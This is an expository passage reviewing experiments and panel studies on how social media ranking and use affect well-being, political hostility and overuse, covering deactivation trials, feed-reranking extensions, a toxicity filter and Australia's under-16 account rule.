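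One of the strongest panels follows nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) analyzed three years of this data, during which average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day. When children used social media more than was usual for them, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later. One standard deviation (SD) of extra use went with 0.07 SD more symptoms in the second year and 0.09 SD more in the third. Earlier symptoms didn't predict later use.

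That result counts against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which depressed children turn to social media over the following year. But a new group of friends or trouble at school could still explain both changes, and the children estimated their own hours of use. Other good panels give conflicting results about the direction. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 12,000 British adolescents and found effects that were small at best and ran in both directions. Correlational estimates of this kind have also differed unpredictably from the results of experiments.

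People leaving a panel can create a false trend. If 1,000 people have an average life satisfaction of 7.0, and 200 of them with an average of 5.0 stop answering, the average of the remaining 800 is 7.5, although nobody has become more satisfied. Analysts can compare the earlier answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, and give more weight to remaining members who resemble the leavers. This doesn't help with people who quit because of something that happened after their last answer.

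A more basic limitation of panels is that they may show no change if a ranking has been making everyone's evenings slightly worse for five years. Researchers can compare heavier use with lighter use, but this doesn't show how the current feed compares with a better one, because nobody in the panel has the better one. Panels are more useful when a company changes its ranking on a known date or gives the new ranking to only some users.

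### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI combined a panel with random assignment. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to use it by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of subject. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

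The first version of the paper reported that the voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. A revised analysis found that neither the form of the chatbot nor the type of conversation had a significant effect.

The design of a chatbot may still make a difference, because the study would probably have missed an effect of 0.05 SD. Each form had about 327 users, and by the formula used earlier for the size of A/B tests, two groups of that size can reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.22 SD, or 0.16 SD with a good baseline. Everyone in the study also used a chatbot, so the random assignment can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

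The paper's more widely reported finding was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the four weeks lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, whichever version they had. The researchers took people's starting levels into account, so the finding is less likely to be explained by heavy users having been lonelier from the beginning. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use. Someone whose roommate moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot for company, in which case taking it away could have made her evenings worse.

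## Experiments that take the service away

Researchers can test whether a service itself makes people feel worse by paying some users to stop using it and comparing them with users who carry on.

### How a deactivation study works

Researchers recruit people who use a service and find out how much money each would want for giving it up. They then choose at random who leaves, as in an A/B test, and survey everyone afterward.

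People may exaggerate their price in the hope of getting more, so many studies set the payment in a way that rewards honesty. Suppose the woman who looks for her sister's photographs would give up her feed for a month for $30, but no less. She names a price, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she leaves and receives the full offer. If it is lower, she keeps her feed and gets nothing. If she asks for $50 and the computer offers $40, she misses a payment she would have accepted. If she asks for $10, she may have to leave for $20. She therefore does best to name her true price, which is called her willingness to accept.

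*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) was an early randomized experiment of this kind, with 2,897 Facebook users. Four weeks without Facebook raised a general measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Two economists from the 2020 study then helped run a much larger one with Meta.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

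*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger experiment, which took place before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta placed invitations at the top of millions of feeds. The researchers selected 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. Meta's staff took part in the research, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

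A random 27% of participants could earn $150 by staying off the service for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Because everyone deactivated and knew the study was about deactivation, the two groups' answers were easier to compare. However, this design measures the effect of five extra weeks away, not the effect of leaving.

Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into one index. The table shows the effects of leaving, with positive numbers for improvements in mood:

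| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Time on the service, per day | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Time on all phone apps, per day | −9 minutes | no significant change |

Some people in the six-week group came back early. On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15% to 20% of that group used the service, compared with about 90% of the other group. The mood figures in the table correct for this by estimating the effect of staying away completely. Without the correction, the Facebook gain would be about 0.052 SD.

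The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. The study tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, so about three could be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The Instagram gain passes with a *p*-value of 0.016, but correcting for the number of tests raises that to 0.139, which is above the threshold. The corrected value for Facebook is 0.002. A reader who cared only about mood from the start could reasonably use the uncorrected value, but the researchers had said in advance that they would correct.

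Two other problems seem unlikely to explain the Facebook result. The people assigned to six weeks off Facebook happened to start in a slightly worse mood, but the analysis adjusts for this. They were also about two percentage points more likely to complete the final survey, but the gain stayed above zero even under the least favorable assumption about who the extra respondents were. However, the researchers can't rule out that some people reported feeling better because they thought they were expected to.

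Seven earlier experiments had found effects ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The largest effect came from a 140-person study of one week without social media. An effect of that size is about the smallest that two groups of 70 can reliably detect, according to the formula used earlier for A/B tests. If the true effect is small, a study with so few people will usually reach significance only if it overestimates the effect, so the larger experiment is a much better guide.

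### Who gained

On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as men of that age or older people of either sex. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger people. The Instagram pattern fits a widespread worry about young women, but the researchers hadn't committed to these comparisons in advance and also looked at several others. The statistical evidence for the differences is also borderline, with *p*-values of 0.062 for the four groups on Instagram and 0.046 for the two age groups on Facebook.

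Heavy users did not gain significantly more than light users, even though leaving changed their days more. People who started in a worse mood did not gain significantly more either, although that group had gained the most in the 2020 study. Politically active people gained slightly more than others, but the difference was not significant, so there is no clear sign that election news was responsible.

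The participants were all volunteers. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the experiment, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the service was not included. The researchers weighted the results to match the wider population on traits such as education and time spent on the service, but volunteers may still differ from that population in ways that nobody measured.

### The same data without the experiment

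Allcott and colleagues also analyzed their data as if there had been no experiment. They compared heavier with lighter users, adjusting for measured differences, and they followed the same people as their use changed. Both methods' estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

Correlations can overstate or understate the harm, so researchers can't correct the panel results in the previous section by discounting them by a standard amount. Where a panel finds a correlation of 0.07 SD between social media use and later depressive symptoms, the true effect could be larger, zero or a benefit. The comparison covers only adults before one election. The errors might be smaller among children or over several years, but researchers can't assume that.

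### Where the time went

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total app time fell by only 9 minutes. They moved the rest to Instagram, web browsers, YouTube and other apps. People who left Instagram moved all of their freed time to other apps.

The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram mostly with TikTok, YouTube and similar services, not with seeing friends or sleeping. If all these services lowered people's mood by the same small amount, switching between them would have no effect on mood, and the experiment would not detect the harm. The 2020 study relied on people's own reports, which suggested a larger shift to offline activities.

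### Leaving a service doesn't test its ranking

A person who deactivates Facebook loses friends' posts, groups, ads and the ranking all at once. A deactivation study measures the combined effect, so it does not isolate low-grade misoptimization, which is the gap between the current service and a better version of it.

The harm from a feed compared with no feed can differ in size, and even in sign, from the harm compared with a better-ranked feed. In the invented example used to discuss yardsticks, a deactivation study would measure the harm from Feed B as 10 points, although the woman would have been 30 points better off with a better ranking. The same study would find Feed C beneficial.

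These experiments can also overstate the harm done by ranking. If pictures of other people's holidays make her envious in whatever order they appear, leaving would improve her mood but changing the ranking would not. These volunteers felt slightly better, by 0.060 SD, without Facebook during an election campaign. To learn how much of that gain a different ranking could have produced, researchers have to change the ranking and leave the rest of the service alone.

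### Paying people to use less

An experiment can also let people keep their accounts and test whether they use them more than they want to. *Digital addiction* restates the results of a 2020 experiment in which 1,933 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and a similar share wanted no change.

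Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want more of it later. A self-control problem means that she uses more than she planned to. The experiment measured the two separately.

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which shows only that people respond to money. But six weeks after the payments ended, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. If past use had no influence on present use, the gap should have closed as soon as the payments stopped.

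To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% used the tool, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they could already stop when they planned to.

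The two results have to be combined because habit makes a lapse of self-control more costly. Suppose temptation adds *a* minutes a day to someone's use, and each extra minute in one period adds *h* minutes in the next. Her extra use eventually settles at:

*a* + *ah* + *ah*² + … = *a* / (1 − *h*)

With invented values of 20 minutes for temptation and 0.4 for habit, the two together add 33 minutes. The researchers fitted a more detailed model to their data and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

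That is more than twice the reduction from the time limits. A limit prevents only the overuse that a person expects and decides to stop, and participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. Some versions of the tool also let people extend a limit immediately. But the 31% depends on the model being right about life without self-control problems, which nobody observed. The 16% was measured directly, although it might have been smaller if the surveys hadn't guided people through setting their limits.

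The model's estimates also varied widely around the average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Paying people to use the apps less raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. It had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The time limits raised the index by 0.04 SD, which was not significant either.

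These 48 minutes resemble the unwanted items in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The experiment can't show how much of that time the companies' ranking causes, because nobody received a less tempting feed. Some of it may come from notifications or from having a phone within reach. Short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020, so the figure could be different now.

*Digital addiction* puts the cost of this overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks. That is about 28 cents for each unwanted hour, a trivial amount each time, but about $20 billion a year across all American users. People can overuse a service and still benefit from it, and the same paper cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. Such estimates usually start from how much one person would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed, and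 that amount can be misleading.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

The payment a student would want for quitting TikTok while her friends stay on it reflects both how much she enjoys it and how much she would mind missing what they are watching. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to separate the two.

They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the final samples. Each user named a price for a four-week break under three conditions. In the first, nobody else at the university left. In the second, the researchers had already offered the other participating students money to leave. In the third, the student decided whether all participants, including herself, would leave together. The averages were:

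| Four-week break | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| Leaving after others have had offers to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows together explain why people keep using TikTok. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, her present situation is worth −$24, because she would pay $24 to have such a campus. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, at −$79. She therefore stays, although she would prefer that nobody on campus used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

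The −$79 is the cost of being left out. This is a spillover, an effect of some people's use on others. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also found more direct evidence of it among students who didn't use the platforms. Of these non-users, 83% would pay to have TikTok switched off on their campus and 56% would pay to have Instagram switched off, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for still using it, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

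The finding weakens the argument that people must benefit from a service because they choose it, but the dollar amounts deserve some caution. Taken literally, the second and third rows of the table imply that students would rather use TikTok when most others have left than when everyone is on it. According to the paper, this fits other evidence that people like having what others lack. Students might also dislike watching their friends stare at phones. To check whether students were hostile to technology in general, the researchers asked another group the same questions about map apps, and those students wanted to keep them. But friends don't usually spend much of their time together looking at maps, so this check can't rule out annoyance at other people's scrolling.

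Many students also doubted that the collective break would happen. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% on average for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so the doubts probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

The answers also depend on the question, since a month's pause during the summer vacation differs from permanent abolition. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a four-week break for everyone, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for the break and 57% would prefer a world without Instagram. Only about half of the users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without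 it, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the results probably overstate how common the trap is. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, which gives them a commercial interest in the idea.

A trap can arise even if a feed is ranked perfectly, because it depends on what friends do. But companies can make the trap harder to escape. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. Such a feature can raise the number of users by making it worse to stay away, without making the service better for them.

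When everyone leaves a platform, the alternatives change too. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed US ban on TikTok with one person's deactivation. People valued other social apps much more under the ban, presumably because their friends would also move to them. Studies of people who leave alone therefore can't predict what people would do, or how they would feel, if a whole group left.

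### Australia's rule for under-16s

Australia appears to offer the missing test because, since December 10, 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the rule with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *Early days, early insights* (eSafety, 2026), the first report from the evaluation, compares what 803 children aged 10 to 15 said before the rule took effect with what they said about three months after.

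| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Said children without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being didn't change significantly. We can learn almost nothing from this about whether removing social media helps children, because most of them still had it. They most often still had accounts because the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

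A rough calculation shows that the survey could have missed a real benefit. If losing an account improves a child's well-being by 0.1 SD, the fall of about ten percentage points in the share of children with an account would raise the average by only 0.01 SD. With 803 children and the strict 1% significance threshold that eSafety applied, the survey could reliably detect only changes of about 0.09 SD or more, assuming that each child's two answers correlate at 0.7.

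The drop in the share of children who think non-users miss out is more interesting, because a collective trap should weaken when fewer people use a service. One child aged 13 to 15 reported missing out less because more friends were now without social media. But eSafety points out that publicity about the rule could have changed children's impressions even if their friends' behaviour had not changed.

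The evaluation also lacks a comparison group of similar children not affected by the rule. Children reported doing more homework after three months, for instance, but the first survey ran into the summer holidays. A separate study by the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, including some too old for the rule. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16. This is weak evidence that the rule reduced use a little, because older teenagers may have been increasing their use anyway.

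The evaluation includes further surveys six months, one year and two years after the rule began. eSafety also plans to compare children who keep their accounts with those who lose them. Enforcement would have to improve a great deal before the results could show what happens when a whole age group leaves. The comparison also lacks random assignment, so the two groups may differ in ways that affect the results. The children who work hardest to keep an account may be those who enjoy it most or those who find it hardest to stop.

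Even perfect enforcement of the Australian law wouldn't remove social media from children's lives. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) point out in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that a 14-year-old could still watch YouTube without an account. YouTube couldn't personalize his feed in the usual way, so children like him would lose much of the personalized ranking but keep the videos.

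## Experiments that change the ranking and keep the service

Researchers can also change the ranking for some users and leave the rest of the service alone. A user keeps her sister's photographs, her groups and the advertisements, and only the choice and order of posts change. This is the closest test of low-grade misoptimization because it compares her feed with another that the company could run. A difference that lasted for months would reveal a shortfall, but it wouldn't prove that a proxy measure had caused it.

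### How an extension reorders a live feed

A company can change a ranking on its own servers, but outsiders need a browser extension that intercepts the feed before it is displayed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built one for Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opened a feed, the extension fetched the first few dozen posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. A program there scored the posts, then reordered them, removed some or added others, and the browser displayed the result as if it had come from the platform. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were.

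This detour takes half a second, and a slower feed might annoy people regardless of its content. The control group's posts therefore took the same detour, with the same delay, but came back in their original order.

An extension can't build the best possible feed for someone, because it can only rearrange posts the platform has already picked or add others the researchers have collected. This one also worked only in desktop browsers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

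### Five rankings during an election

Stray and colleagues wanted to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 American adults used the extension, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

| Ranking | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning |
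| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that didn't fit the usual image of either party |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The researchers had planned to pool the results from the five new rankings. On average, the rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD, which is like a height difference of about 2 millimeters, relative to how much people vary in height. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been widening by about 0.6 points a year, so the change reversed about two and a half years of widening.

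The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The rankings did make people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, lowering an index of it by 0.038 SD. The index combined participants' reports of whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world.

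Most of that decline came from two rankings. Add News lowered the index by 0.068 SD, and Challenging Stereotypes lowered it by 0.064 SD. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed other posts to make room. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down did better, reducing hostility by 0.042 SD with no significant effect on people's experience.

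These results are evidence against the idea that almost any thoughtful ranking would serve people better than the platforms' own. They are weaker evidence about the best feasible ranking, because the researchers chose these five rankings to improve political relations, not to give people time on the platforms that they would be glad they spent. The trial could also have missed an effect on well-being as small as the one on hostility.

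Phone use probably weakened all the effects. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, so some could have spent most of their time on phones, with the ordinary ranking. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout rates didn't differ between rankings, so the comparison is still fair, but it describes desktop users who were willing to stay in the study, most of whom leaned Democratic. By the final survey in January, most of them had used their new ranking for three to four months, not six.

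A company deciding whether it could afford such a change would look first at time spent. The new rankings reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The increase implies that X's existing ranking wasn't already maximizing active time. It also suggests that some alternatives would cost the company little or nothing, though it isn't evidence that people benefited, as the potato chip example showed.

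### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel better when an extension hides toxic posts and comments on the same three platforms. The extension used Perspective, a program from Google's Jigsaw unit that predicts what share of people would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation. It hid anything that scored above one third.

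The researchers ran the trial twice, during the 2024 election campaign and again in the summer of 2025, and analyzed data from 664 people. The filter cut toxic content from about 7.8% of what people saw in their feeds to almost nothing. After six weeks, people with the filter reported *more* symptoms of anxiety and depression, by 0.15 SD. On the clinical questionnaires, that was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. At the start, 31% of participants scored above the usual cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one questionnaire, and the filter raised that share by 12 percentage points. The researchers estimated the cost at $158 per person, which depends on further assumptions.

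To test whether hiding posts of any kind might unsettle people, the researchers had the extension hide a similar share of posts at random for some of the control group. These people did no worse than controls whose feeds it left alone. Compared with random hiding, the toxicity filter raised symptoms by 0.20 SD. Participants with the filter were no more likely than others to report that their social media experience had changed, so they probably weren't reacting to the idea of being censored.

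Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, more than any other outcome they examined as a possible cause of the harm. A friend's furious post about a school closure is toxic by Perspective's standard, but it also tells the reader what her friend is upset about. The harm was concentrated among users of Facebook and X, where people follow one another, and was close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, which is organized by topic. It was also larger for people who saw more posts from friends and acquaintances. Many of the hidden posts were on the reader's own side. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favored the reader's party, 11% favored the other party, and the rest were unclear.

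The exact size of the harm is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The estimate is also surprisingly large. In the experiment with Meta, which used a different questionnaire, staying off Facebook for five extra weeks improved mood by only 0.06 SD. The estimated harm from hiding one post in 13 on a desktop computer is more than twice that.

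Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis. The losses were similar with and without the filter, but people who stay in a study for six weeks may react differently from those who leave. The evidence on loneliness is weaker still, because the researchers added those questions late. The 0.34 SD estimate comes only from the second run and is based on 342 answers, two from each person. When the researchers added later answers from the first run, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD.

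The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which shared three researchers with this trial, found no effect on well-being from its five rankings taken together. That doesn't contradict the filter's result, because only one of the five was designed to push toxic posts down, and users can still see a lowered post if they scroll far enough.

Still, the trial shows a risk in repairing a feed by removing what looks bad. A toxicity score is itself a proxy, and a company that drove it to zero could satisfy its critics while leaving its users slightly worse off. That would be low-grade misoptimization with a different target. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labeling toxic posts so readers can decide whether to open them, and moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of celebrities and institutions. But their trial measured only the effect on readers, and the person a post insults may be much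 better off if fewer people see it.

### A feed built to limit extreme users

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers can control the whole ranking instead of rearranging the results of a secret one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial, published in May 2026, in which a team at Northwestern and the University of Chicago recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each person had a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less space to people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

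Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile toward the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is among the most direct evidence that ranking by engagement can give users a feed they like less than a feasible alternative, but it is limited. The difference appeared only after the election, when many of Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users had just seen their candidate lose, and the university's account doesn't include the size of the difference. The engagement feed was also the researchers' imitation of the feeds on large platforms, which draw on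 far more data and may be better at finding posts that people enjoy.

The third feed made toxic posts rarer without removing them all, which may explain why its users fared better than those with the toxicity filter. But the two trials also measured different outcomes. People can enjoy a service more and still feel lonelier, and neither team measured both enjoyment and loneliness.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

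The simplest alternative to a ranked feed is a chronological one. X already offered this as a setting, so Gauthier and colleagues could test X's real ranking on phones and computers without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned people to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

Before it began, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. For about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, it tests what happens when the ranking is switched on. For about 3,800 others, it tests what happens when the ranking is switched off. The table shows the effects in SD, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

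| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18* | −0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the ranking on made people's opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less conservative by a similar amount, which suggests that the effect lasted after people stopped using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed participants posts by conservative activists, and some participants began to follow them. Those activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. After seven weeks with the ranking on, a participant's chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from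 conservative accounts than if she had never switched it on. People who turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw many of the same writers.

The logic can be written in two lines. Let *d* be the direct effect of today's ranking, and *f* the effect of the accounts that people follow because an earlier ranking showed them. Then:

Effect of switching on = *d* + *f*

Effect of switching off = −*d*

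The first result was 0.12 SD and the second was close to zero. If both groups of users react the same way, *d* is also close to zero, and nearly all of the effect comes from *f*, which a switch-off test can't detect.

However, the two groups may not react in the same way. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but nobody measured some other traits that could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one, such as how much each person likes to be in control. The effect on opinions also seemed to be limited to Republicans and independents, although the study was too small to be sure.

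The same problem could hide a small loss of well-being. Suppose years of ranking have led the woman to follow 40 accounts she wouldn't have looked for, including the man with the vise. Her feed lowers her well-being by 10 points an evening, 3 from tonight's ranking and 7 from those 40 accounts. A test that switches her to chronological order would restore only 3 points, and an evaluator who relied on it would miss the other 7. A long-run holdout has the same weakness if the company draws it from existing users. A better test would assign people at random on the day they open an account, before ranking has influenced whom they follow.

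The table shows no sign that the ranking harms well-being, whether it was switched on or off, but the evidence is weaker for switching it on. The published figures imply that switching it on could have lowered well-being by as much as 0.10 SD or raised it by as much as 0.04 SD. Switching it off is unlikely to have improved well-being by more than 0.03 SD. So a chronological feed probably brings existing users of X little relief in the first seven weeks, but the ranking's effect on people who have never used it remains uncertain.

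### The null results from Meta

During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users saw a noticeably different mix of political posts and used the services less, but their political attitudes and hostility toward the other party didn't change, according to Gauthier and colleagues. In related experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, and again found no effect on attitudes.

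The Meta experiments can't distinguish between ranking having no political effect and ranking having an effect that lasts after it is switched off. Participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiments switched the ranking off, so either would have produced these results. The results therefore don't prove that ranking is politically harmless.

Switching X's ranking on didn't change hostility between parties either, so there is less need for a hidden effect to explain the null result on hostility. The new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did reduce it, as did those in an earlier ten-day experiment on X that pushed hostile political posts down. This is probably because the researchers designed these rankings to reduce hostility, whereas a chronological feed shows the newest posts, including angry ones. So even when a chronological feed does no better than the company's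 ranking, a third feed may do better than both.

### A campaign that retrained the ranking

A temporary change can also have lasting effects on a ranking, because the ranking learns from what people do. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user after one reminder.

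*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

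The researchers' explanation is that the ranking had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would watch, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data on their interest. The reminders supplied that data, and recommendations shifted toward celebrity news and the kinds of videos that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games, anime and sports. The shift lasted after the bonus ended. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, didn't change, so users hadn't simply become fonder of the app.

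With so many users, chance can't explain the increase, but its cause is less certain. Nobody outside the company saw the ranking model update. The clips may also have worked partly as advertisements. Luo and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole increase but can't rule it out. The estimates imply that late-night use almost doubled among people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus, a startling response to one clip of less than 30 seconds.

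Luo and colleagues describe the new recommendations as better matched to what users want. That may be true of a celebrity fan at eight in the evening, but it is doubtful at three in the morning, and the platform itself had started the campaign because it thought late nights were bad for people. The researchers didn't ask users how they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up, so the study doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

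It does show how a well-meant change can strengthen what it was supposed to weaken. A company that judged the campaign by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success. The danger is greatest when a company adds a helpful feature to a ranking that is still tuned for engagement.

The extension trials could have the same problem, since people with a filtered feed click on different things and the platform uses their clicks to choose what to show them next. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked whether the platforms had begun to send more or fewer toxic posts to people with the filter, and found no clear difference over six weeks.

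### What changes when everyone's feed changes

All these trials changed what some people read, but writers carried on as before. A writer with 100,000 readers, ten of whom are in a trial, won't notice that those ten now see fewer of her angry posts. If the platform changed the ranking for everyone, her angry posts would lose much of their audience, and she would have a reason to write differently. Similarly, an experiment on a few thousand YouTube viewers could have measured how much misleading thumbnails annoyed them, but not how many fewer such thumbnails creators would have made if the ranking hadn't rewarded clicks.

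The Bluesky trial had this limit. The engagement feed didn't significantly change what its users posted, liked or shared, but only about a third of the 2,000 participants had that feed, so nobody on Bluesky had much to gain by writing for it.

Stray and colleagues expect the full effect of a better ranking to be larger than the one they measured, because a trial with scattered participants can't capture spillovers. Journalists and politicians might write more constructively to keep their audiences, and earlier research suggests that people who become less hostile share fewer hostile posts with their friends.

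But writers might also learn to satisfy the new score without improving what they write. The researchers had planned to reward nuance but dropped the idea when they found that their nuance detector mostly measured comment length. That mistake would have wasted some of a few thousand people's time in a trial, but on a whole platform it would have taught everyone to write longer comments. A chronological feed rewards whoever posted last, which gives publishers a reason to post more often. Nobody can tell from the user-level trials which of these responses would be strongest.

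To measure these harms, somebody has to change the ranking for a whole community of readers and writers. A company could do this in a few randomly chosen countries, or a government could require it.

### Australia's choice of default

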